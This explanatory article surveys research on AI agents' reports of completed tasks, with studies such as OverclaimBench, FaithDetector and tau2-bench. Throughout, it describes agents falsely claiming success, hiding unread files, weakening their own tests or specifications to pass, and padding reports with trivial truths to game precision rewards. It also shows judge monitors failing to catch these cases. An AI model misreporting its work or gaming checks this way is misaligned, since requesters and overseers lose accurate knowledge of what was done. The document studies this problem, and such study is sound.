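# Who decides what counts as success when AI agents report on their own completed tasks

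## What does an agent claim when it says a task is done?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps using tools, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a web browser or a database. People use agents to repair software, book travel, search the web and clean up data. The person or organisation that wants the task done is the requester. Each attempt at a task is a run, which leaves a full record of the agent's actions and the result of each one. When the agent stops, it usually writes a work report, its own account of what it did and achieved. These reports range in length from the single word "Done" to several pages.

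For many requesters, the work report is the main thing they read. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe developers who hand over a programming task and then use the report to decide what to accept. Agents that resume the work in a later session also rely on such reports. Yang and colleagues split each report into claims, meaning single checkable statements, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the 435 reports they sampled. An agent can also fill a report with true, easily confirmed claims while the task remains undone. It therefore matters who decides what must be true for the task to count as done, and the agent itself often helps decide.

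A task's success criterion is the condition the work must meet to count as done. A verifier is a program, model or person that decides whether a claim is true or a success criterion is met. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* compares these three kinds of verifier. Programs are fast and cheap, but they can reject valid answers that take an unexpected form. Models handle open-ended work better but need to be calibrated against human judgement. Human experts set the standard but are slow and expensive. The guide also distinguishes an agent's report from the outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation.

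Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, build that separation into their definition of an agent. They define it as a system made up of the model, the software that supplies its tools and instructions (the harness), the environment in which it acts, and the user or institution that delegates the task. They call success verifiable only if someone can check it using evidence outside the model's own narrative, which rules out asking the same model whether it believes it succeeded.

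### Four roles

Delegated work involves four jobs: requesting it, doing it, stating what it achieved, and checking that statement. When four different people do these jobs, each has a chance to catch the others' errors. A single agent can do several of these jobs, and sometimes all four.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a command that largely separates doing a task from judging whether it is done. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains that the user types a condition, for instance that all the tests in a certain folder pass. After each turn of Claude's work, a second, smaller model reads the conversation and decides whether the condition is met, not yet met or impossible. The smaller model runs no commands and opens no files, so it can judge only what Claude has already brought into the conversation. Anthropic therefore advises users to choose conditions that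 Claude's own output can demonstrate. Claude still supplies the evidence for the check, so a fault stays hidden if Claude never runs the command that would expose it.

A model can also decide part of what is being requested. In March 2026, Anthropic described a system that builds whole applications. A planner agent expands a prompt of one to four sentences into a full product specification, a generator agent writes the code, and an evaluator agent clicks through the running program. One sentence asking for a retro video game maker became a plan with sixteen features, including sound effects, music and an AI tool for drawing characters, so the planner decided most of what the finished program would contain. The engineer who built the system used a separate evaluator because agents tended to praise their own work, even when it was plainly mediocre.

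Some training methods deliberately have a model both define success and attempt the task. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a model plants a bug in working software and then weakens the software's tests so that they no longer catch it. The same model, under a different prompt, then tries to repair the software, and the repair succeeds if it passes the original tests. Similarly, in *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (2025), an agent explores an environment and writes tasks, each with a function to verify it, which are then used to train an agent to carry them out.

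Such merging can still produce a better model. The model that Wei and colleagues trained gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real programming problems. One likely reason is that a program checks each planted bug against the original software, which the model did not invent, and rejects the bug unless it causes enough previously passing tests to fail.

An agent can complete a task without correctly reporting that it has. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) placed agents in simulated houses where they saw only a first-person camera image and received no signal that an action had worked. An agent might turn on a lamp as instructed, fail to recognise that the task was complete, and keep walking about until its steps ran out. The researchers therefore measured both how often the house reached the required state and how often the agent also ended with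 a report that matched it. Two models reached the required state in 40.4% and 39.9% of episodes, but they also reported it correctly in only 37.1% and 17.4% of episodes, respectively.

### A constructed example

In a hypothetical case, a club keeps a contact list of 1,000 records, each with a name, a birth date, an email address and one or more phone numbers. Some people appear more than once, so the records describe only 940 people. The requester asks an agent to merge the duplicates without losing anyone.

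The agent writes a script that merges all records with the same email address. Each person uses only one address in the list, so the script catches all 60 surplus records. But 15 of the addresses are shared by two family members, either a married couple or a mother and her son, and the script merges each pair into one record with one name and one birth date. The finished list has 925 records, and 15 people are missing from it.

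Three claims that the agent could put in its work report fare very differently:

| Claim | How to confirm it | True? | Would it show that the request was met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The script finished without errors | Read the last lines of the run's record | Yes | No |
| No two records share an email address | Search the finished list once | Yes | No |
| Each of the 940 people appears exactly once | Work out who the people are, then look for each of them | No | Yes, if it were true |

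The first two claims are true, and they are much easier to confirm than the third. Confirming the third requires judging which records belong to the same person, which is the task the requester delegated.

Suppose someone adopts "no two records share an email address" as the success criterion. This criterion is weak, because work that fails the request can still satisfy it. The faulty list of 925 records passes, and so would an empty list. The criterion is also strict, because it rejects some work that meets the request. A correct list would hold 940 records, thirty of which would share fifteen addresses, so it would fail the check.

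Both faults occur in practice. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) discusses a specification (a precise statement of which behaviours are allowed) for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. Expert reviewers had labelled the specification strong. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists but did not require the result to include every common element, so a program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it. Anthropic's guide to evaluation illustrates excessive strictness with Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. If a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, and the tests look in only one place, an agent can do what the task asked and still fail.

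### Three questions about a claim

A requester who receives a work report needs to find out whether its claims are true, whether they cover the request, and whether the request was what the requester needed. Evidence that settles one of these questions may be useless for another.

Whether an agent's claim is true is the easiest question to study, because the record of the run is often enough to answer it. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review collections of files and compared the final reports with the files whose contents the agents had seen. They define an overclaim as a claim contradicted by the record of the agent's run, such as saying it read a file it never opened. The definition does not depend on the agent's intent or the quality of the delivered work.

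A claim can be false without being an overclaim in this sense. If the agent with the contact list had printed the merged groups, and fifteen of them showed two different birth dates, its own record would contradict its claim that everyone still appears. If it had never looked at the groups, the claim would be just as false, but the record would only fail to support it. Yang and colleagues count unsupported and contradicted claims together, so their figures do not measure quite the same thing as those of Smyth and colleagues.

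Coverage concerns whether an agent's claims establish everything the requester asked for. Smyth and colleagues describe omissions in which an agent leaves some files unread, doesn't explicitly claim to have read them all, and doesn't mention the gap, so every sentence of its report can be true. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that had to update a pull request, a proposed change to a shared software project. It merged the changes, passed 225 tests, sent the result to a branch of the project and reported "Done". The tests and the upload were real, but the pull request drew on a different branch, in the contributor's own copy of the project, so the changes had not reached the pull request.

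An agent can also complete a task but report it inaccurately. Another agent in the same collection created four new to-do files but reported that the total had risen from 6 to 14, when it had risen to 10. Yang and colleagues conclude that task success and faithful reporting are distinct properties, and that evidence of the first does not establish the second.

Machine-checked proof does not close the coverage gap by itself. A verifier can prove that a program satisfies a formal specification, but *SpecRL* (2026) points out that the verifier cannot detect whether the specification is too weak. In the extreme case, the specification's only condition is "true", which any program satisfies.

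The remaining question is whether the work meets the requester's need, which the request may express badly. Engineers have long kept this question separate. In its systems engineering guidance, NASA distinguishes verification, which provides evidence that a product meets every stated requirement, from validation, which shows that the product works as its customers and users expect in the place where they will use it. A product can pass verification and fail validation. If the agent had returned a contact list with all 940 people but kept only one phone number for each, it would have met the request to lose no one, but the list would be useless to a club secretary who needed the emergency numbers.

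In a smaller example from Lahiri, the instruction "remove duplicates", applied to the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, may mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. A program can follow either reading perfectly. In software testing, a test oracle is whatever determines whether an output is right for a given input, and Lahiri argues that the user is the only oracle for whether a specification is correct. Tests and proofs can check a program against a specification, but the intention behind the specification exists only in the user's head.

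A poor criterion can also hide good work. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5, given a flight-booking problem in a standard test, used a loophole in the airline's policy to find a better solution for the user than the test's writers had foreseen. The test marked the run as a failure. An actual airline might not have welcomed the loophole, since it also has a stake in the booking.

### Three forms of the problem

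Statements that are true but don't prove the task is done enter an agent's work in three main ways. First, the agent's closing report lists facts, such as that a script ran without errors, and the requester takes them as proof that the task is complete. Second, the agent writes the tests and specifications that its own work must satisfy. *Re:Form* (2025) describes a model that exploited its reward during training by writing specifications weak enough to pass trivially. Third, when finished runs become training data, a developer can give a failed run a new task description that it does satisfy, as Ding (2026) does in *AgentHER*. This method could turn the list of 925 records into a flawless answer to the request "leave one record for each email address".

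## How often do agents' reports of finished work match the work?

Researchers have checked agents' reports against the record of the run, which shows what the agent did and saw, and against the final state of the environment, which shows what it achieved. Both checks have found many false reports, but the rates vary too much between settings for one figure to describe agents in general.

### Claims about reading files

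Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review tasks, to test whether agents read everything in a collection and admit it when they don't. In one task, the agent turns a software team's backlog of 519 documents into a planning brief. In another, it checks 240 mathematical proofs before sign-off. In the three code tasks, it audits the security of a billing service, reviews infrastructure settings, and decides whether a payments service is ready for release. Each prompt also asks the agent to explain how it scoped its review.

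The tasks are long but feasible, since the tools work and the largest collection fills 76% of the smallest context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) among the eight proprietary models tested. Those eight ran in their makers' own command-line programs, while four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs.

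A program works out each run's coverage from the record, without any model's judgement. For every file, it lists the lines that occur in no other file in the collection, then searches for them in everything the agent's tools returned. The file counts as touched if at least one of those lines appears, even if only in keyword search results. A file name in a directory listing isn't enough. The program also counts anything read by subagents, the helper agents to which the agent hands parts of the work. Even by this generous measure, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs.

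A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compares the agent's report on each incomplete run with the list of touched and untouched files. Every run ends up with one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| All files touched | At least one unique line from every file reached the agent | 32.1% |
| Admission | Some files remained untouched, and the report discloses the gap | 13.3% |
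| Omission | Some files remained untouched, and the report neither mentions the gap nor explicitly claims a full reading | 18.7% |
| Explicit overclaim | The report claims a full reading of files that the agent never touched | 35.9% |

Smyth and colleagues classify both omissions and explicit overclaims as misleading, and 80.4% of the incomplete runs had reports of one kind or the other. In an extreme case, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all in full. The judge's verdicts were fairly stable, with all eight agreeing for 91.1% of the incomplete runs when it assessed each run eight times. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report was an omission or an explicit overclaim.

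That distinction changes how the models compare. Grok-4.6 explicitly overclaimed in only 8 of its 100 runs, fewer than any other model, but left a gap unmentioned in 54. Claude Opus 5 explicitly overclaimed in 36 runs and never simply omitted a gap. Overall, 75.6% of Grok-4.6's incomplete reviews were misleading, compared with 59.0% of Opus 5's, because Opus 5 admitted the gap more often. Counting only false statements would make Grok-4.6 look much more honest than Opus 5.

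A report can mislead in this way without containing a false sentence. In the release check, GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". It had done both, but compiling a file doesn't show its text to the agent, and the agent had never opened 85 of the modules. One of those 85 contained a serious defect, which the report didn't mention. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims would encourage them to leave things out.

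The defect was one of several that Smyth and colleagues had planted to see whether incomplete reading mattered. Each collection contained one to four, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off. Runs that touched every file missed 32.4% of the planted defects, compared with 42.0% for runs with omissions and 58.2% for runs with explicit overclaims. Runs that admitted a gap missed the most, 76.8%, though readers of their reports at least knew that the review was partial. This rate was high partly because admissions were common in the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot.

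These figures pool tasks of different difficulty, so they don't isolate the effect of false reporting. The link between reading the code and reporting defects is much clearer, since agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had seen all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not.

In a separate experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited the use of subagents, with 600 runs in each condition. Requiring subagents made agents read more and cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195. It didn't make agents more candid about the reviews they left incomplete, and the share of these that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The number of misleading reports still fell, from about 276 to 183, because far fewer reviews were incomplete.

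The rates apply to demanding reviews, not to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. They also chose large, nested collections partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour.

### Reports from real programming work

The 37.24% figure from Yang and colleagues comes from a sample of reports in SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. One researcher compared each report with the conversation and tool output that preceded it, and another verified the labels. Of the 162 reports with an unfaithful claim, 100 contained at least two such claims. The developers had all chosen to log their sessions and publish them with their code, and abandoned sessions may have left no log. Yang and colleagues therefore present the figure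 as a description of their sample, not as an estimate for the whole collection.

In a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported, 69.3% overstated task success. In one case, an agent tested a plugin's startup with a mock client, a stand-in for the real program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

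Another 13.3% of the claims misreported an observation. One agent filtered a code checker's output down to a line recording that 236 files had been checked, then announced "All clean", although that line could appear alongside errors. Another 12.4% gave faulty technical explanations, often by presenting a guess about a cause as established. The final 8.3% misattributed evidence. For example, an agent reported that a new fix was "deployed and healthy" when the health check had examined an older version. The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims fell into more than one category. The set contains only errors that a user noticed and the agent admitted, so subtler errors may follow a different pattern.

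Sorting out a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further user turns (median three) and 12.71 minutes of agent and tool time (median 5.57). These times exclude the time users spent reading, testing or typing, so they don't measure human effort. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% in a random sample from other sessions, though some of that dissatisfaction may have been with the broken software.

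Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to pick out the claims in a report and check them against the record of the run, with their four categories as a guide. One agent reported building a list with "infinite scroll", but FaithDetector found that the code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button.

Across 2,356 claims, FaithDetector achieved a macro-F1 of 93.06%, compared with 80.42% for the same model given a single plain question about whether the report contained unfaithful claims. Macro-F1 averages performance on faithful and unfaithful claims and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. FaithDetector found 86.98% of the unfaithful claims, compared with 59.71% for the plain question, and about one in eleven of its alarms was false. The human labels and the detector may share some errors, which would inflate these scores.

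### Claims against the final state

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' claims with the state they left the environment in. Most runs came from tau2-bench, a simulated customer-service test in which agents change flights, process returns and troubleshoot phones. A program decides whether each run reached the required state.

Of 9,876 runs by eight models, 1,730 failed. Advani sorted the closing messages of the failed runs by searching for phrases such as "successfully" and "I cannot". The agent claimed success in 35.6% of the failures and acknowledged the problem or handed over in 43.5%. The rest were ambiguous. Human labels for 200 of the messages matched the automatic labels 91.5% of the time.

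False claims of success made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecoms tasks. The simulated customer there can check the system's state independently, which may discourage false claims. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, since only one of the three domains works this way and it produced just 15 false successes. The share also varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to argue in its written reasoning that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

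Advani found a similar pattern in AppWorld, where agents operate personal apps and finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so there is no closing message to interpret. In 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, the agent had written "success". This figure excludes runs that ended without an entry and two agent designs that always wrote "success" when they finished. The models, which include GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, are also several generations old.

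A common way to monitor agents is to have another model read the run and judge whether it succeeded. Advani tried five judge models on tau2-bench with a range of prompts, and used AUROC to measure how well their scores separated false successes from real ones. AUROC is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best result was 0.64, and no judge did better even with the full task specification.

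Advani attributes the judges' errors to confident language. Three judges rated the completeness of failed runs on a scale from 0 to 1, and they gave runs that ended by claiming success 0.27 to 0.36 points more than runs that ended by admitting failure. Wording can't be the whole explanation, because the best score of 0.64 came from a test in which the judge did not see the closing message. In AppWorld, where the best score was 0.54, the judges saw only the sequence of calls to the apps. Advani found that they treated longer and more complex sequences as evidence of success.

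A simple classifier that counts words and word pairs did better on tau2-bench, scoring about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. If staff reviewed the 10% of runs it ranked most suspicious, they would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best judge, but half of the runs they reviewed would be false alarms. The score fell below 0.7 when Advani trained the classifier on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. The classifier had learned the wording typical of false successes in one kind of service, and it did not check whether the database had changed.

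The judges in these tests included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so their scores may understate what current models can do. GPT-6 Astra did far better in Yang and colleagues' tests, but there it checked individual claims rather than deciding whether a whole task had succeeded.

### Robot tasks

Two robot benchmarks found very different rates of false completion claims, even though they tested some of the same software. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 simulated manipulation tasks, such as solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle or inserting a graphics card. The agent sees the scene through cameras and must decide for itself when it has finished. A separate program scores the outcome and gives the agent no feedback. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, claimed completion at the end of 82.1% of its failed attempts. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, did so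 in 70.9%.

The agents often had enough evidence to recognise their failures. For 23 of the tasks, Bai and colleagues showed a fresh judge model only the final camera images the agent had already received. The judge recognised the failure behind 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. In most cases, the agent had claimed completion without looking again.

Bai and colleagues added automatic checks that reported any failed grasp or placement to the agent. The share of failed attempts that ended in a completion claim fell only from 87.5% to 81.2%, and the success rate did not change. Checks on individual steps can miss failures because an agent can carry out every movement correctly and still leave the task undone.

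Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CodeActionBench*, tested agents on 25 simulated robot tasks, with three attempts at each. They instructed the agents to end an attempt when the task was complete or they couldn't proceed, and to state explicitly whether they had succeeded. GPT-6 Astra in Codex falsely claimed success in 3 of its 20 failed attempts (15.0%). Claude Opus 5 did so in 34.2% of its failed attempts in the researchers' own software and 26.8% in Claude Code.

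Some failed attempts hit a time or tool limit before the agent made any claim. Without those attempts, the share of failures reported as successes rises to 18% for GPT-6 Astra and to about 48% for Opus 5 in both programs. The opposite error was rare. GPT-6 Astra reported failure once after succeeding, as did Opus 5 in Claude Code.

GPT-6 Astra in Codex claimed success in 70.9% of its failures on one benchmark and 15.0% on the other. The benchmarks differ in their tasks, cameras and controls, and the 15.0% figure comes from only 20 failures, so this comparison doesn't show why the rates differ. Requiring agents to state whether they succeeded may make them more careful, but neither study compared the same tasks with and without that requirement.

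How serious the problem looks also depends on the denominator. The rate of false claims among failed attempts shows how candidly an agent reports failure. A requester reading a report doesn't yet know whether the attempt failed, so they also need the rate of false claims across all runs. The table gives both rates, with those for all runs calculated from the published figures.

| Study and agent | What counts | Among failed or incomplete runs | Among all runs |
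|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues, all models | Overclaim or undisclosed gap | 80.4% | 54.6% |
| Advani, tau2-bench, all models | False claim of success | 35.6% | 6.2% |
| Bai and colleagues, Claude Code | False claim of completion | 82.1% | 24.6% |
| Bai and colleagues, Codex | False claim of completion | 70.9% | 20.0% |
| Lyu and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra in Codex | False claim of success | 15.0% | 4.0% |
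| Lyu and colleagues, Opus 5 in the researchers' software | False claim of success | 34.2% | 17.3% |
| Lyu and colleagues, Opus 5 in Claude Code | False claim of success | 26.8% | 14.7% |

The tau2-bench agents produced few false reports overall mainly because they succeeded in 82% of runs. If they reported the same way on harder tasks, they would mislead requesters much more often. Bai and colleagues also found that 26.0% of Claude Code's claims of completion were false, as were 21.8% of Codex's. This rate is the most useful figure for someone who has just received such a claim.

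### What developers measure

AI companies have begun to track false completion claims in their system cards, the testing reports they publish with new models. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's cards for the Claude 5 models include scores for such claims, and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on its subagents' claims without verifying them.

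Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to falsely claim to have completed tasks. This finding comes from an automated audit of the model's behaviour, and the card's summary gives no rate. The summary also describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It more often follows instructions to assert something it knows to be false when it judges the harm to be low. A model that makes fewer false claims about completing tasks may therefore not be more honest in other ways.

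OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The flags cover misaligned behaviour in general, so the drop doesn't show how much false completion claims changed.

### True reports that prove too little

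A report can pass checks for false statements and still give the requester no good reason to accept the work. Yang and colleagues suggest that, for the plugin that hung, the agent could have faithfully reported that startup with a mock client took 19 milliseconds and that startup in the real program still had to be checked. If the agent had reported only the mock-client test, its claim would have been true and easy to confirm, and a detector of unfaithful claims would not have flagged it, even though the user's plugin didn't start.

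OverclaimBench catches some reports of this kind, but only when the agent has left a whole file untouched. In 17.8% of the runs where the agent touched every file, it saw fewer than half of the lines. Reading the lines doesn't guarantee a sound review either. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof to sign off, in some runs it restated the faulty step in its correct form and certified the proof, even though it could have truthfully claimed to have read the file.

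Comparing the outcome with a success criterion avoids this problem, but someone must first write a suitable criterion. The benchmark designers did so for the customer-service, app and robot tasks. Even there, the researchers counted false claims of success, not reports that listed true but inadequate evidence. Such a count would exclude the two true claims about the faulty contact list, because neither is a claim that the task succeeded. These studies' closest measure of reports with inadequate evidence is the 18.7% of OverclaimBench runs with an omission, which covers only unread files.

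## Why would an agent choose claims that are easy to confirm?

If a claim is true, everything that follows from it is also true. If an agent could truthfully report that each of the 940 people on the club's contact list appears exactly once, it could also truthfully report that the list has at least 900 records, and that the list isn't empty. Each of these claims is weaker than the one before, because it rules out fewer ways for the work to have gone wrong. For the faulty list of 925 records, the first claim is false but the other two are still true.

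If claim A implies claim B, then B is at least as likely to be true as A. An ideal verifier that checks only whether the evidence supports a claim would therefore never score a weaker version of the claim below the original. Real verifiers only approximate this, since one that searches the web may find no page stating something obvious. The weakest claims are true whatever the agent did, such as the claim that a program meets a formal specification that every program satisfies.

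A claim that is easy to confirm, such as "no two records share an email address", can also be irrelevant to the request. It still passes because the check doesn't measure how useful the claim is to the requester.

Suppose the claim that everyone appears exactly once has a 60% chance of being confirmed and is worth 10 to the requester, while the claim that there are at least 900 records has a 99% chance and is worth 1. If each confirmed claim earns one point, the strong claim earns 0.60 points on average and the weak one earns 0.99. If the reward is multiplied by the claim's value, the strong claim earns more, with an average of 6.0 points against 0.99.

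False claims can also do harm, so the weaker claim is sometimes better. If a false report would lead the secretary to delete the original list, a loss of 20, the strong claim would be worth −2 on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20). An agent rewarded only for confirmation does better with the weak claim whether or not caution is warranted.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, built a system that weakens claims deliberately. If the evidence shows that an agreement was signed in Geneva but doesn't support the stated year, the system drops the year. Their scoring gives 1 point for a supported claim in its original form, 0.6 for a supported but vaguer version, nothing for an omission and −1 for an unsupported claim. On 11,705 claims, they compared fixed thresholds for weakening a claim with thresholds tuned to this score:

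| Version | Share of remaining claims supported | Specificity kept | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 92.3% | 100% | 0.846 |
| Fixed thresholds | 99.3% | 86.3% | 0.852 |
| Tuned thresholds | 98.7% | 93.8% | 0.913 |

A verifier that measured only support would choose the fixed thresholds, which lost more than twice as much detail for a gain of 0.7 points. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) describes training a model to weaken its own claims, making them less specific when it is less confident.

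### Selection without intent

An agent can come to prefer claims that are easy to confirm without intending to mislead anyone. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and a program or another model scores them. In one common method, GRPO, the model produces several answers to the same prompt, and training makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely. If one report on a task scores 0.70 and another scores 0.90, training favours whatever distinguishes the second, which may be better work or claims that are easier to confirm. Training has this effect even if the model has no information about why the report scored well.

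In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) worked out when this process teaches a model to bluff. In one of their settings, a model must say whether a short Python program is correct. If it calls the program buggy, it must supply an input that makes the program fail, and it receives a reward *r* only if a checker confirms the failure. If it calls the program correct, it receives a reward *b* without any check, so it can bluff by calling a buggy program correct and always receive *b*.

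If the checker accepts the model's counterexamples with probability *p*, and each accepted one earns a reward of *r*, an honest attempt earns *pr* on average. It beats a bluff, which earns *b*, only when *pr* is greater than *b*. One code model started with *p* = 0.735, so with equal rewards its honest attempts earned 26.5% less on average than bluffing, even though most of them were right.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this threshold on logic problems, programs and school mathematics. In the mathematics tasks, the model received the guaranteed reward for answering "I don't know", the weakest answer available. No training run with *pr/b* above 1 collapsed, which they define as giving the honest answer in at most 20% of the relevant cases. Some runs slightly below the threshold also avoided collapse, because the model's attempts improved before bluffing could replace them.

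Unlike these bluffs, a trivial truth in a work report passes a real check, but the agent faces the same choice between a safe reward and a risky one. Raising the reward for the harder claim helps only up to a point. When Bottman and Oblomkov raised *pr/b* to 3, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

In their experiments, training made a model bluff on logic problems, but a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity could still recover the right answer. The training had changed the model's verdicts without erasing the information needed to get them right.

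### The arithmetic of a checked report

Suppose a work report contains ten claims and a verifier finds support for seven. Its precision, the share of its claims that the evidence supports, is 0.70. If the requester needs to know twelve particular facts and the seven supported claims establish seven of them, the report's coverage, also called recall, is 7 out of 12, or 0.58.

The agent can raise its precision in several ways without doing any more work:

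| Change to the report | Supported claims | Precision | Required facts covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 10 | 0.70 | 7 of 12 |
| Delete the three unsupported claims | 7 of 7 | 1.00 | 7 of 12 |
| Add twenty trivial truths | 27 of 30 | 0.90 | 7 of 12 |
| Keep only the safest claim | 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 1 of 12 |

Deleting the three unsupported claims helps the requester. Adding trivial truths wastes the requester's time and makes the unsupported claims harder to spot. Keeping only one claim leaves out six facts the agent had established. Precision rises in all three cases, so a reward based on precision alone increases for the two ways of gaming it as well as for the improvement.

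### Evidence from factual writing

The closest evidence comes from research on long factual answers, such as biographies. A common scoring method, FActScore, breaks an answer into small claims, checks each against Wikipedia and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily a model could inflate this score. Mistral-7B's ordinary biographies scored 54.0%. After the researchers trained it to write vague ones, which said, for example, that a footballer "is part of a football squad", it scored 83.0%. Training it to repeat safe facts in different words gave 78.0%. Even GPT-2, a much weaker model, reached 82.2% by being vague.

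Jiang and colleagues' remedy, Core, filters the claims before anyone checks them. It discards any claim that follows from another and gives more weight to claims that are hard to guess from generic statements such as "this person exists". With the filter, Mistral-7B's ordinary biographies scored 49.6%, its vague ones 36.2% and its repetitive ones 21.9%.

Other automatic scores have similar weaknesses. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, found that adding contentless sentences to summaries inflated most of the scores they tested. Scores from a language model prompted to judge the summaries directly were inflated least.

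Both studies manipulated the text on purpose, so they show that the scores can be exploited, but not whether ordinary training would lead a model to exploit them. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a reward for the average truthfulness of its claims. On one benchmark, its precision rose from 0.435 to 0.724, but its recall, measured here as the number of supported claims against a target of 32, fell from 0.661 to 0.369. On another benchmark, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's only 15.3% of the time. The reward also included a small penalty for length, but versions trained with the same penalty and a large enough reward for coverage did not lose recall.

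*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) also found that rewarding factual accuracy alone could lead a model to write much shorter, less detailed answers. An answer with one correct fact and no errors has the same perfect precision as an answer with fifty, but is far easier to produce. The researchers saw a similar effect when they trained a model to imitate the most precise of ten answers to each question. Its average precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported facts per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. The same training taught the model a new format for its reasoning, which may explain part of the drop.

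The reinforcement learning reward divided the number of supported claims by the total number of claims plus one, which made very short answers less attractive. A single correct claim scores 0.50, while fifty correct claims score 0.98. But the formula didn't account for whether the claims were relevant. In an early experiment, the model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

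To discourage such answers, Chen and colleagues added a reward for relevance, given when a judge preferred the answer to a reference model's. They also tried a separate reward for detail. The table shows averages over six benchmarks. A different judge compared the final answers with the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported facts per answer | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
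| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, little weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision and detail together produced the most accurate but least popular answers. Chen and colleagues found that the model had added general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. With the relevance reward, precision was 1.6 points lower than when precision alone was rewarded, but the answers were more popular than the original model's.

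In an October 2026 reproducibility study, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues looked for such filler in the output of five training methods, including that of Chen and colleagues. They found true but irrelevant claims in about two fifths of the long responses from each method that answered at length, and Chen and colleagues' reward rose with the number of filler claims in a response. The fifth method, FAITH, had the highest precision on biographies because it wrote only one very short sentence, with an average of 0.4 supported claims.

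These results show that the reward gives credit for filler, but not that training caused the filler. When Amatya and colleagues stopped counting irrelevant claims as supported, precision on biographies fell by 4 to 7 points for the methods that gave long answers and by about 7 points for the untrained model. A human audit found that their relevance filter also removed too many claims, as it was correct on 99% of those it kept but only 55% of those it removed. The researchers used only a tenth of the original amount of training for Chen and colleagues' method, so a full run might have produced more filler.

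### Coverage of a list the writer did not choose

A developer can reward coverage as well as precision by fixing a list of required facts in advance. A common way to combine the two is their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. In the ten-claim example, the original report scores 0.64, and keeping only the safest claim cuts the score to 0.15. The agent can still raise its score by padding the report, since adding the twenty trivial truths brings it to 0.71.

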